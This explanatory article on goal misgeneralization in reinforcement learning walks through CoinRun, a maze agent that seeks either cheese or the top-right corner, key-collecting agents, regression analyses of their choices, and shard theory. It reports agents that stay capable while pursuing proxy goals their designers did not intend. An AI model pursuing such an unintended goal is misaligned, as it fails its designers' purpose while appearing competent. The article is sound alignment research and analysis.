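# Mixed, context-dependent behavior when an AI agent's candidate goals are separated

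## Tests that separate candidate goals, and what counts as a mixed result

An AI agent that learns by trial and error can end up with a goal its designers did not intend, even if it performs well in training. To find out which goal it has learned, researchers place it in situations where the likely goals call for different actions and record what it does. Some agents follow one goal throughout. Others waver or head for different targets in different situations, and none of the goals the researchers considered explains everything they do. The best-studied cases come from simple video games and mazes, where experimenters can run thousands of trials and decide where every object goes.

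These agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture of the game, and takes an action, such as a move to the left. The environment changes in response, and a reward function written by the designers returns a number, the reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as when the agent reaches its target or time runs out. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action probabilities in each situation. Here it is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts these numbers so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. It is designed to increase the return, the sum of an episode's rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count slightly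 more. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### Why training leaves the goal open

This procedure rewards the network's actions but doesn't directly specify its goal. Suppose a mouse learns to run mazes where the cheese is always in the top corner. A policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner take the same steps and earn the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish between them. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are candidate goals, meaning goals an experimenter thinks the agent may have learned. If the designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese, then "reach the cheese" is the intended goal and "reach the corner" is a proxy goal, which matched the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

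Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. Two goals are ambiguous in a training environment if they have the same optimal policies under every condition that training includes. The paper proves that if a training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training, it may then output one that optimizes the wrong goal in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the goal an agent learns depends on the network's inductive biases (roughly, which rules it learns most easily) and on chance, including the random initial values of its parameters.

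Telling the goals apart therefore takes situations in which they disagree. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise definition for single levels, a level being one particular layout of the game. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}$ for the same quantity under the proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

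$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than a chosen margin $C$. In a cheese maze where the proxy target is the top-left corner, a level with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is usually distinguishing, because a proxy-optimal policy could walk to the corner and stay there until time runs out. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the level is non-distinguishing because every policy gets zero return under the intended goal.

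The definition identifies levels that could train an agent out of the proxy goal, but it is slightly too broad for choosing test levels. Suppose the only way to the corner runs across the cheese, and eating the cheese ends the episode. The corner is then out of reach, so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal of reaching it. Some of those policies avoid the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that heads for the corner will eat the cheese anyway. In a good test level, *all* policies optimal for the proxy must do badly on the intended goal, which is close to what Friedl and colleagues require of goals that "substantially diverge".

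A separating test runs a trained policy, with no further training, in situations where candidate goals that favored the same actions during training now favor different ones.

### The clean case: CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on versions of the game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. Their standard training run lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 generated levels, which varied in other ways but all had the coin in the same place.

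They then put the coin at a random accessible spot. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. "Move right" describes this behavior much better than "get the coin". "Go to the end wall" fits it equally well, and it took a further experiment to exclude that goal.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Informally, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns low reward in a new environment because it keeps acting capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there quickly compared with learning from scratch. Without that condition, an agent that cannot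 do the task might be mistaken for one pursuing a different goal.

Even this case isn't perfectly clean. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and used that to work out how often a fully indifferent agent would miss the coin. Their trained agent reached the end without the coin less often than an indifferent agent would. It may have had a weak tendency to seek the coin, although deaths along the way could explain part of the gap.

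### When no candidate fits

The definitions work well for CoinRun because one other goal accounts for nearly all of the agent's behavior. They work less well when behavior falls between two goals. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, formalizes misgeneralization by requiring a second reward function that the agent maximizes in both training and the test. An agent that goes to the cheese in most mazes and to the corner in the rest maximizes neither of the two obvious reward functions. It is also unclear whether its reward is low, because Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes.

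Shah and colleagues found a case of this kind in their Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can collect shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps, long enough that it often destroyed all the monsters. The candidate goals ranged from "prefer shields only while there are monsters" (intended) to "prefer shields always". Once the monsters were gone, the agent collected fewer shields and more apples, but not nearly to the extent that an agent trained on long episodes did. Shah and colleagues place its goal "in the middle of the spectrum", which amounts to adding a candidate goal after seeing the data. That may be justified, but the test alone doesn't establish that it is.

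A test that separates candidate goals gives a mixed result when no single candidate explains all of the agent's choices. Several different patterns of behavior can produce a mixed result, and a single average can hide which one occurred.

A mixed result may reflect differences between agents rather than mixed behavior within any one agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting values and the training levels. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most could still navigate the mazes well. It therefore makes little sense to ask which goal this training procedure produces. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. In a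 later batch of 512 agents, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

One agent can also choose differently in different situations. The standard example is a maze agent that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, in a partly predictable way (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for such patterns by fixing the walls and the mouse's starting square, trying 122 positions for the cheese, and coloring each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there. Some of the resulting maps have "blind spots", cheese positions where an otherwise successful agent does badly.

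An agent may also choose at random, going one way on one run of a maze and the other way on another run of the same maze, because its policy gives probabilities and it draws its actions from them. An even split across different levels doesn't establish this. Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had no overall preference between a red line and a yellow gem while remaining fully competent, but preference was measured as a share of 1,000 different levels. An agent that always took the line in half of those levels and always took the gem in the other half would get the same score.

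The same ambiguity affects a much larger test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, then ran each agent for 100 episodes with every possible pair of objects. They gave each object a score and modeled the chance of choosing A over B as a function of the difference between their scores. For pairs held out of the fitting, the scores predicted the more frequent choice about 90 percent of the time, so the preferences are orderly across pairs. But the 100 episodes for each pair pool different mazes, so a 70–30 split could come from chance or from the layouts. Each agent also had only one random seed, so an odd preference could come from its training tasks or from the seed.

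Some agents change their behavior partway through an episode. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests with them, rewarding it only for opening chests. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally the keys already in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen, distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. A tally of final outcomes would show the unopened chests but not the change in behavior.

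Finally, the agent may reach neither target. Mini and colleagues mention mazes in which their agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and Brown and Young count such episodes separately. Often this is a competence failure, meaning the agent can't reach a target whatever it pursues. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. But an agent with some third target would also leave both alone, so the count alone doesn't show incompetence.

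### Seventy cheeses in a hundred trials

Suppose an experimenter trains ten agents with different random seeds and runs each agent once in each of the same ten mazes. Every maze has a fork with the cheese one way and the corner the other, and every trial ends at one of the two. The agents reach the cheese in 70 of the 100 trials. At least three explanations fit this result.

| What is going on | Cheese trials per agent (of 10) | Cheese trials per maze (of 10) | One agent repeated in one maze |
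|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents always seek the cheese, three always the corner | 10 for seven agents, 0 for three | 7 in every maze | Same target every time |
| All agents seek the cheese in the same seven mazes and the corner in the other three | 7 for every agent | 10 in seven mazes, 0 in three | Same target every time |
| Every agent picks the cheese with probability 0.7 on every trial | Scattered around 7 | Scattered around 7 | Cheese about 7 times in 10 |

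Breaking the total down by agent shows whether the first explanation holds. If the third explanation were true, an agent's count would fall between 5 and 9 about 92 percent of the time, and a count of 0 would occur about six times in a million, so chance does not explain three zeros among ten agents. Breaking the total down by maze tests the second explanation in the same way.

Neither breakdown is enough if each agent has its own set of mazes in which it picks the cheese, say six for one agent and eight for another. Both columns of totals then scatter around 7, much as they would by chance. Repeated runs settle the matter. Suppose one agent runs five times in each of the ten mazes. If its choice depends on the maze, it makes the same choice all five times in every maze. If it instead picks the cheese with probability 0.7 on each run, its five choices match in about 17 percent of mazes ($0.7^5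 + 0.3^5$), and the probability that they match in all ten is about two in a hundred million.

Repeating a run can reveal mixed behavior only if the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. If the experimenter always takes the most probable action instead, every run of a maze with no randomness of its own is identical, and an agent with a 51 percent chance of choosing the cheese appears to choose it every time.

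In real tests, an agent's choice can also be hard to identify. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they treated reaching an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it. At those rates, an agent that reached the cheese in 70 of 100 trials would have set out for it in about 83. And if some trials end at neither target, the other 30 could be trials in which the mouse reached the corner or got stuck against a wall.

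Sorting a mixed result this way shows where the variation lies but not what causes it. When an agent's choices vary with the situation, there are three main explanations. The agent may have several competing tendencies, which are learned pulls toward different kinds of target whose strength can vary with the situation. It may have one unlisted goal, which explains all its choices but was not among the candidates. Or the test may be flawed or the agent may lack competence, in which case the mixed result is weak evidence of what the agent pursues.

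## The maze agent that sometimes seeks the cheese and sometimes the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent, a network, in the same project as their CoinRun agent. Mini and colleagues ran the trained network in thousands of new mazes and tried to predict from each layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were good enough to show that the choice depends on the layout, but it is less certain which features of the layout matter.

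### Training and test mazes

Each maze lies on a 25×25 grid. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and walls fill the space around the smaller ones. No maze contains a loop, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two open squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

The policy is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across every part of a picture. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million adjustable numbers. At every step it receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze, so the cheese is always in view. It has no memory of earlier steps.

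During training, the cheese sat on a random open square in the top-right 5×5 region. The reward and the amount of training were the same as for CoinRun. By the end, the agent reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

This training gave the agent a little more information about the intended goal than CoinRun's did. An agent that went to the top-right square and stopped there would often have missed the cheese, which could be several squares away. "Reach the corner" was therefore not an optimal goal in training, and it is a proxy goal only in a loose sense. But for most of a typical training episode, the cheese and the corner lay in the same direction, so the two goals required different moves only in the last few steps.

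### What the mouse does

The agent samples its actions, so a single run shows only one of the paths it might take. To see more of its possible behavior, the team put the mouse on each open square of a maze, recorded the policy's action probabilities there, and drew an arrow for their net direction.

In many mazes the arrows lead from the start to the cheese, but in others they lead past it. In one maze with the cheese in the bottom-left part, the mouse can head for the top-right corner even from three squares above the cheese. In another, the arrows point toward the cheese only in squares right next to it and toward the top of the maze everywhere else. Mini and colleagues write that the mouse usually goes to the cheese when near it and otherwise follows a path toward the top right.

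The cheese's distance from the mouse doesn't fully explain whether the mouse goes for it, though. In one maze, the mouse takes a four-square detour to get cheese that lies far along its way to the corner. In another, it skips cheese close to the start that would take only a two-square detour. The skipped cheese is nearer to the mouse's route by either measure of distance, but much farther from the corner.

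"The corner" is also a loose description of where the mouse goes when it doesn't go to the cheese. In one of the team's most-studied mazes, it settles on the right-hand side, far below the 5×5 region where the cheese used to be. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but decided this was a mistake after finding several more. The mouse often reaches the region, particularly when no cheese is nearby, but it sometimes stops in places that fit neither candidate goal.

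The mouse has even more trouble finding cheese in an unfamiliar corner. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a separate study of the same agent, the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner in 40 percent of 1,000 mazes of size 15×15. Its success rate was extremely low in 25×25 mazes. According to the same study, the mouse very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze.

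### Predicting the choice

A maze can separate the two goals only if it has a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. Mazes in which the cheese lies on the path to the corner have no such square. Because the mazes have no loops, each has at most one decision square.

In their paper, Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They discarded the uninformative mazes, which left 5,239, and computed eleven features for each remaining maze. Ten of the features were the path distance and the straight-line distance between five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

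They then fitted logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure looks for coefficients that give high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. The team's version also adds a penalty proportional to the coefficients' absolute sizes, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero. With the three features they finally kept, the fitted model is

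$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.355 - 1.405\,a - 0.577\,b - 0.516\,c,$$

where $a$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $b$ is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and $c$ is the straight-line distance between those same two squares. All three coefficients are negative, so more distance of any kind makes reaching the cheese less likely.

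To test the model, the team fitted it on 80 percent of the mazes and predicted the outcomes in the other 20 percent, repeating this with ten random splits. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese", which is the share of mazes where the agent reached the cheese.

The improvement rules out a mouse that picks the cheese with the same probability in every maze. Some of the remaining 17.6 percent of outcomes may be due to chance rather than to features the team overlooked. In a set of 100 mazes, the policy's median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square was 0.81, so even a model that knew each maze's probability exactly would get some single runs wrong. With only one run per maze, the data can't show how much of the error comes from chance and how much from missing features.

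An earlier analysis by the same team used four features and did slightly better, reaching 83.3 percent accuracy on 2,000 mazes after fitting on 8,000 others. Its baseline was also lower, at 69.1 percent, so it gained 14.2 points over its baseline, compared with 11.0 for the later model.

The baselines differ because each is the agent's success rate in a different sample of mazes, but it is not obvious why the later rate is higher. The paper reports excluding mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. Both exclusions remove mazes where the cheese is easy to get, which should lower the success rate. An earlier account of the same 5,239 mazes mentions only the first exclusion, so it is unclear whether the team applied the second. The first analysis also concerned mazes with decision squares, but its description doesn't make clear how many of its 10,000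 mazes had one. Chance may be enough to explain the difference, since the gap of 2.3 points is a little under two standard errors if the 69.1 percent comes from 2,000 mazes.

### From coefficients to probabilities

Turning the coefficients into probabilities for a particular maze requires the units of the distances. Mini and colleagues don't give them, but they can't be squares of the maze. If they were, cheese five squares from the corner and one step from the decision square would give $z = 1.355 - 7.025 - 0.577 - 0.516 \approx -6.8$, or about one chance in a thousand of reaching the cheese, and the chance would be even lower in most mazes. The mouse actually reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

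The team presumably standardized each distance by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The numbers fit this guess well. If the standardized distances follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the coefficients imply an overall success rate of about 71 percent. The following example is illustrative because it rests on this guess.

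When all three distances are average, $z = 1.355$ and the agent's probability of reaching the cheese is 79 percent. When all three are one standard deviation below average, $z = 1.355 + 1.405 + 0.577 + 0.516 = 3.853$ and the probability is 98 percent. When all three are one standard deviation above average, $z = 1.355 - 1.405 - 0.577 - 0.516 = -1.143$ and the probability is 24 percent.

The cheese's distance from the corner has the largest effect on the probability that the agent reaches the cheese. If both distances from the decision square stay at their averages, that probability falls from 94 to 49 percent as the cheese moves from one standard deviation nearer the corner than average to one standard deviation farther away.

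The model describes whether the mouse reached the cheese, which isn't quite the same as which way it chose to go. A mouse that set out for the cheese but wandered off or got stuck counts as a failure. Since the agent samples its action at every step, a longer path gives it more chances to stray. Some of the apparent effect of path distance could therefore come from accidents along the way.

The team got better evidence on this point by editing mazes by hand. They moved walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, then checked the policy's probabilities at the decision square. The longer path reliably made the first step toward the cheese less likely, which accidents later in the run can't explain.

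### Distances that move together

The distances are closely related, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between these two distances across the 5,239 mazes is 0.886. When two features are this strongly correlated, which statisticians call multicollinearity, a regression can shift weight from one coefficient to the other with little effect on its predictions.

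For the same agent, a regression on the full set of mazes gave coefficients of −0.577 for path distance and −0.516 for straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In a separate regression on about 550 mazes, they were −0.348 and −0.745. Both pairs add up to −1.093, so the combined effect of being far from the cheese was the same, but the larger share had moved from path distance to straight-line distance.

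The variance inflation factor is a common measure of the problem. It is the multiple by which a feature's correlation with the other features increases the variance of its coefficient's estimate. The factor is about 4.65 for these two distances, above the usual warning level of 4, so their coefficients' standard errors are more than twice what they would be if the features were unrelated. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05, which makes its coefficient much easier to interpret.

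Mini and colleagues caution against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs, and on what happens to accuracy when they remove a feature:

| Feature | Accuracy using it alone | Coefficient in the three-feature model | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path distance, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
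| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Removing the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, by far the largest drop from removing any single distance. Removing either the path distance or the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese barely lowers it, because the other can replace it. Removing both leaves only the distance between the cheese and the corner, and lowers accuracy by 5.1 points to 77.3 percent. So the mouse's distance from the cheese clearly helps to predict what it does, but we can't tell from these figures whether path distance, straight-line distance or both are responsible.

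An ordinary reward-seeking agent values later rewards less. If it weighed a fixed reward for cheese against a fixed reward for the corner, its choice would depend on the number of steps to each, and the straight-line distance to the cheese through the walls would make no difference. The team therefore treated an effect of straight-line distance as a hint that the agent has several competing tendencies.

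The evidence for that effect is weak. Removing straight-line distance from the model lowers its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of 5,239 mazes. The paper reports that its conclusions held up on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, but according to the team's earlier account, removing this feature did not lower accuracy in that batch. Hand-edited mazes also provide less evidence here, because it is hard to change the straight-line distance without changing the path, and the few edits the team managed gave mixed results. The paper therefore expresses strong confidence that path distance influences the choice and more caution about straight-line distance. The confidence about path distance rests mainly on the edited mazes, since removing it from the model lowers accuracy by even less, 0.5 points.

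The distance from the cheese to the corner has stronger support, but it partly measures the size of the maze, which was not among the eleven features, because only a large maze has room for cheese far from the corner. The low success rate with cheese in the bottom-right corner of 25×25 mazes has the same ambiguity, because those mazes are bigger and the cheese in them is also farther from the top right. The team's hand-edits again help, as they found that moving the cheese relative to the corner changed the agent's choice, though they describe this experience as extensive but not rigorous.

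### The feature that pointed the wrong way

The fourth feature in the team's first analysis was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the farther the mouse was from the region when it had to choose, the more likely it was to get the cheese. The team had expected the reverse, because a decision far from the region looks less like the situations where the agent had earned its reward.

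On its own, this feature predicted outcomes slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and its coefficient was negative. The coefficient became positive only when the model also included the other distances. The team later found that several discarded features behaved this way and that the accuracy gains from adding them did not accumulate. They concluded that the positive coefficient was a statistical artifact and dropped the feature.

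They may have been too quick to do so. A change of sign is a warning, but it can also happen when a real influence shows up only after the regression accounts for others. If the corner attracts the mouse less from far away, the mouse should be more likely to go to the cheese when it is farther from the corner, which is consistent with the positive coefficient. The regressions can't distinguish this explanation from an artifact. The coefficients also depend heavily on the choice of features. The coefficient for the distance between cheese and corner was −2.786 in the first analysis, about twice its value in the later three-feature model.

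To choose their three features, the team first fitted a model with all six that individually beat the baseline. That model reached 84.1 percent accuracy, but two of its features (the distance from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region) were almost duplicates, with variance inflation factors above 100. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, only three features kept the negative coefficients they had when fitted alone, so the team used those. The three-feature model was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the six-feature one.

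The published coefficients disagree in sign for one of the three features, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Mini and colleagues give its coefficient in the six-feature model as +0.523, but the team's earlier account of the same regression gives −0.523. The negative value must be correct, because Mini and colleagues describe this feature as one of the three whose sign never flipped, and its coefficient is −0.516 in the three-feature model and −0.515 when a fourth feature is added to that model.

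The paper and the earlier account also disagree, to a smaller degree, about a further check in which the team fitted models on 200 random subsets of the features. The paper reports that none of the three chosen features ever changed sign, while the earlier account reports a few changes for the distance from cheese to corner. Those changes would be unsurprising in subsets that also included that feature's near-duplicate, but they make the results less consistent than the paper implies.

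The team also chose the features after watching videos of the agent's runs. They formed impressions of what influenced it, then tested distances that captured those impressions. Most of the results reappeared in the second batch of mazes, which guards against the worst consequences of choosing features this way but can't reveal an influence that nobody thought to measure.

### Agents trained with other cheese regions

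All these regressions describe one network, and its behavior might have been an accident of its training run. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, from 1×1 to 15×15. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-feature model to 13 of them, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the agents trained on the 1×1 and 2×2 regions because those agents did not go after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

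The distance from the cheese to the corner and the path distance from the decision square both had negative coefficients for all 13 agents (between −1.212 and −2.286 for the first, and between −0.276 and −1.606 for the second). These two effects are evidently not specific to one network. The team also retrained networks of the same design and saw similar behavior. Even the agent trained on the 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

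The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was weaker. Its coefficient was negative for nine agents, exactly zero for three, and positive for one. With so few mazes per agent, and with distance so closely correlated with the number of steps, a small but real effect could produce this pattern. But the regression's penalty tends to keep one of two nearly interchangeable features and shrink the other, so it could also produce some negative coefficients if the agents responded only to the number of steps.

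## The view that the agent has several tendencies that compete

The researchers who studied the maze agent half expected a mixture before they began. They were working from shard theory, an account of how reward shapes goals, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. Turner also worked on the maze project.

Pope and Turner first applied shard theory to people. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they analyze human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

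### From reward to tendencies

Turner argues that reinforcement learning agents usually don't try to get reward, though people often describe them that way. Reward arrives after the agent has acted, and the training algorithm uses it to strengthen whatever computations produced the action. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that detect trash and the parts that grab it. None of those parts has to represent reward, so the robot may not end up pursuing reward itself. Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from the results of its actions, such as proximal policy optimization, which was used to train the maze agent.

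If reward strengthens whatever contributed to it, it can strengthen several tendencies at once. Early in training, a mouse that drifts toward the top right finds the cheese more often than one that wanders. Stepping onto an adjacent patch of yellow also makes the mouse more likely to find the cheese, so reward should strengthen both habits.

A shard is simpler than a full goal. It may be inactive most of the time, and it need not plan. Pope and Turner's example is a baby who has learned to reach for juice in situations like those where it drank juice before. If the baby has also learned to seek adults' attention, it may go back and forth between the bottle and a face without ranking the two.

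*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) restates this as a claim about neural networks, in which shards are loosely connected circuits that each favor some behavior that earned reward in the past. A circuit is more active the more the current situation resembles those in which its behavior was rewarded, and the active circuits compete through a function that turns their outputs into action probabilities. The essay also considers an alternative, "one big circuit", in which every reward adjusts the whole network and no part belongs to a particular behavior. It found mixed evidence, as convolutional image classifiers looked more like one big circuit, while language models seemed to contain more separable ones. The maze agent's network is convolutional, which favors the "one big circuit" view, but its layers also add their outputs to a running total, which the essay suggests could encourage separate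 circuits.

### Adding up the pulls

The view becomes easier to examine as a formula. In situation $x$, let tendency $i$ give each possible action $a$ a score $s_i(x,a)$. The policy adds the scores and converts the totals into probabilities:

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{S(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{S(x,b)}},\qquad S(x,a)=\sum_i s_i(x,a).$$

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork where its only moves are "up", which leads to the corner, and "right", which leads to the cheese. The corner tendency gives "up" a score of 2. The cheese tendency gives "right" a score that shrinks with distance, say 4 when the cheese is two steps away and 0.5 when it is twelve steps away. Each tendency gives the other move a score of zero.

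| Where the cheese is | Score for "up" | Score for "right" | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps to the right | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Twelve steps to the right | 2 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Not in the maze | 2 | 0 | 12% |

With the near cheese, the probability of going right is $e^4/(e^4+e^2)=0.88$. With the far cheese, it is $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^2)=0.18$. The agent has the same tendencies in both cases, and only the strength of one differs.

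The final outcomes should be more lopsided than these first steps. The agent has no memory, so it makes a new choice at every square. A mouse that happens to step toward the far cheese is still pulled more strongly toward the near one and will probably turn around. An agent with two competing tendencies can therefore look decisive in most mazes.

The same model shows why training might leave both tendencies in place. Write each score as a strength $w_i$ times a pattern $f_i$ that is 1 for moves toward the tendency's target and 0 for other moves. When an action turns out better than expected by an amount $A$, the basic version of this kind of training changes each strength in proportion to

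$$A\Big(f_i(x,a)-\sum_b P(b\mid x)\,f_i(x,b)\Big).$$

A tendency that favored the successful action gains strength, and one that favored a different action loses strength. If both targets lie upward and both strengths start at zero, the mouse goes up half the time, and the bracketed term equals 0.5 for both tendencies. Once each strength reaches 3, the mouse goes up 99.8 percent of the time and the bracketed term is about 0.0025. Learning at that square has almost stopped, and both tendencies remain.

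In the last few steps of a training episode, however, the cheese and the corner often lay in different directions, and only the cheese gave reward. Those steps strengthen the cheese tendency and weaken the corner tendency. To explain the mouse's actual behavior, the strengths have to vary with the situation, because otherwise the cheese tendency would be stronger everywhere and the mouse would always prefer cheese. The network could then learn to favor the cheese near the top right, where the two tendencies conflicted in training, without learning to favor it elsewhere. This fits the regressions, in which the distance from the cheese to the corner was the best single predictor.

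### What the team predicted

Turner had already described the general pattern in an online discussion of shard theory, using an imaginary agent trained to find a red exit somewhere in the right half of a maze. Turner suggested that the agent might separately learn to go right and to go to red things, so it would head toward red squares when it could see them and go right when it couldn't. Turner could draw on earlier experiments in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in top-right regions of various sizes. Those agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

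To guard against hindsight bias, members of the maze team wrote down their own predictions during the project, and they published a questionnaire before releasing any results so that others could do the same. Respondents were asked to divide their confidence among a single objective, several goals that depend on context, and "something else weirder". One respondent put 80 percent on a single objective but also gave an 85 percent chance that the team would conclude the policy combined at least two sub-policies, so the options were apparently less exclusive than they looked.

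Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioral experiment: checking whether the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is closer in a straight line when the number of steps is the same. Shard theory gives a reason to expect this effect, because whenever the mouse earned its reward in training, the cheese was right beside it in the picture. A tendency formed in those moments might respond to cheese that looks close, even with a wall in between.

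The first regression agreed with the prediction, though later evidence for the effect was weak. Even a solid effect would support shard theory less than the team hoped, because a mouse with a single goal might estimate path length badly, using straight-line distance as an easy substitute. The prediction separates shard theory from an ideal agent that counts only steps, but an imperfect agent with one goal could show the same effect.

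Two of the team's expectations were also wrong. In the first regression, the coefficient for the fork's distance from the top-right region had the opposite sign from what the team expected. The team had expected at least a cheese tendency and a corner tendency, but in some mazes the mouse stopped somewhere else. The team eventually concluded from these mazes that no combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top-right region" describes the agent's goals, and that there must be more than two shards. It still thought the agent had some kind of top-right goal, but it didn't list the others.

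### Pursuing the means along with the end

Several tendencies also seem natural in another case, the agent that collects keys and opens chests, though its two targets didn't compete in training. Each chest takes one key to open. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. A strong tendency to collect keys was useful in training because every key could open a chest, but in the test only half of the keys were useful.

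On the competing-tendencies view, reward strengthened both the agent's tendency to go to keys and its tendency to go to chests, because opening each chest required both. When keys are scarce, the agent soon runs out of them, so it alternates between collecting keys and opening chests. When keys are plentiful, the tendency to go to keys remains stronger until none are left, and the agent goes to the last chest only after that. The view would also explain why the agent occasionally tries to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Collecting them again wouldn't let it open anything more, but they look like the objects that the tendency responds to.

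The agent's mistake often loses it little reward. Its training discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the last chest by only about 10 percent. The agent loses much more if it never reaches the chest, but Langosco and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They found a much lower average return in the test than in training, but the drop is hard to interpret because the most an agent can earn also depends on the number of chests.

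Langosco and colleagues summarize the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". An agent that cared only about keys would have no reason to open chests, since opening one uses up a key. "Collect keys" is therefore not a complete account of the behavior, although an agent with a single goal that includes both objects could behave in much the same way.

### Why a mixture can do well in training

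*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines how training selects among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. An agent can have several motivations, and the essay calls a combination an "optimal kludge" if its parts, with the right weights, together earn the maximum reward.

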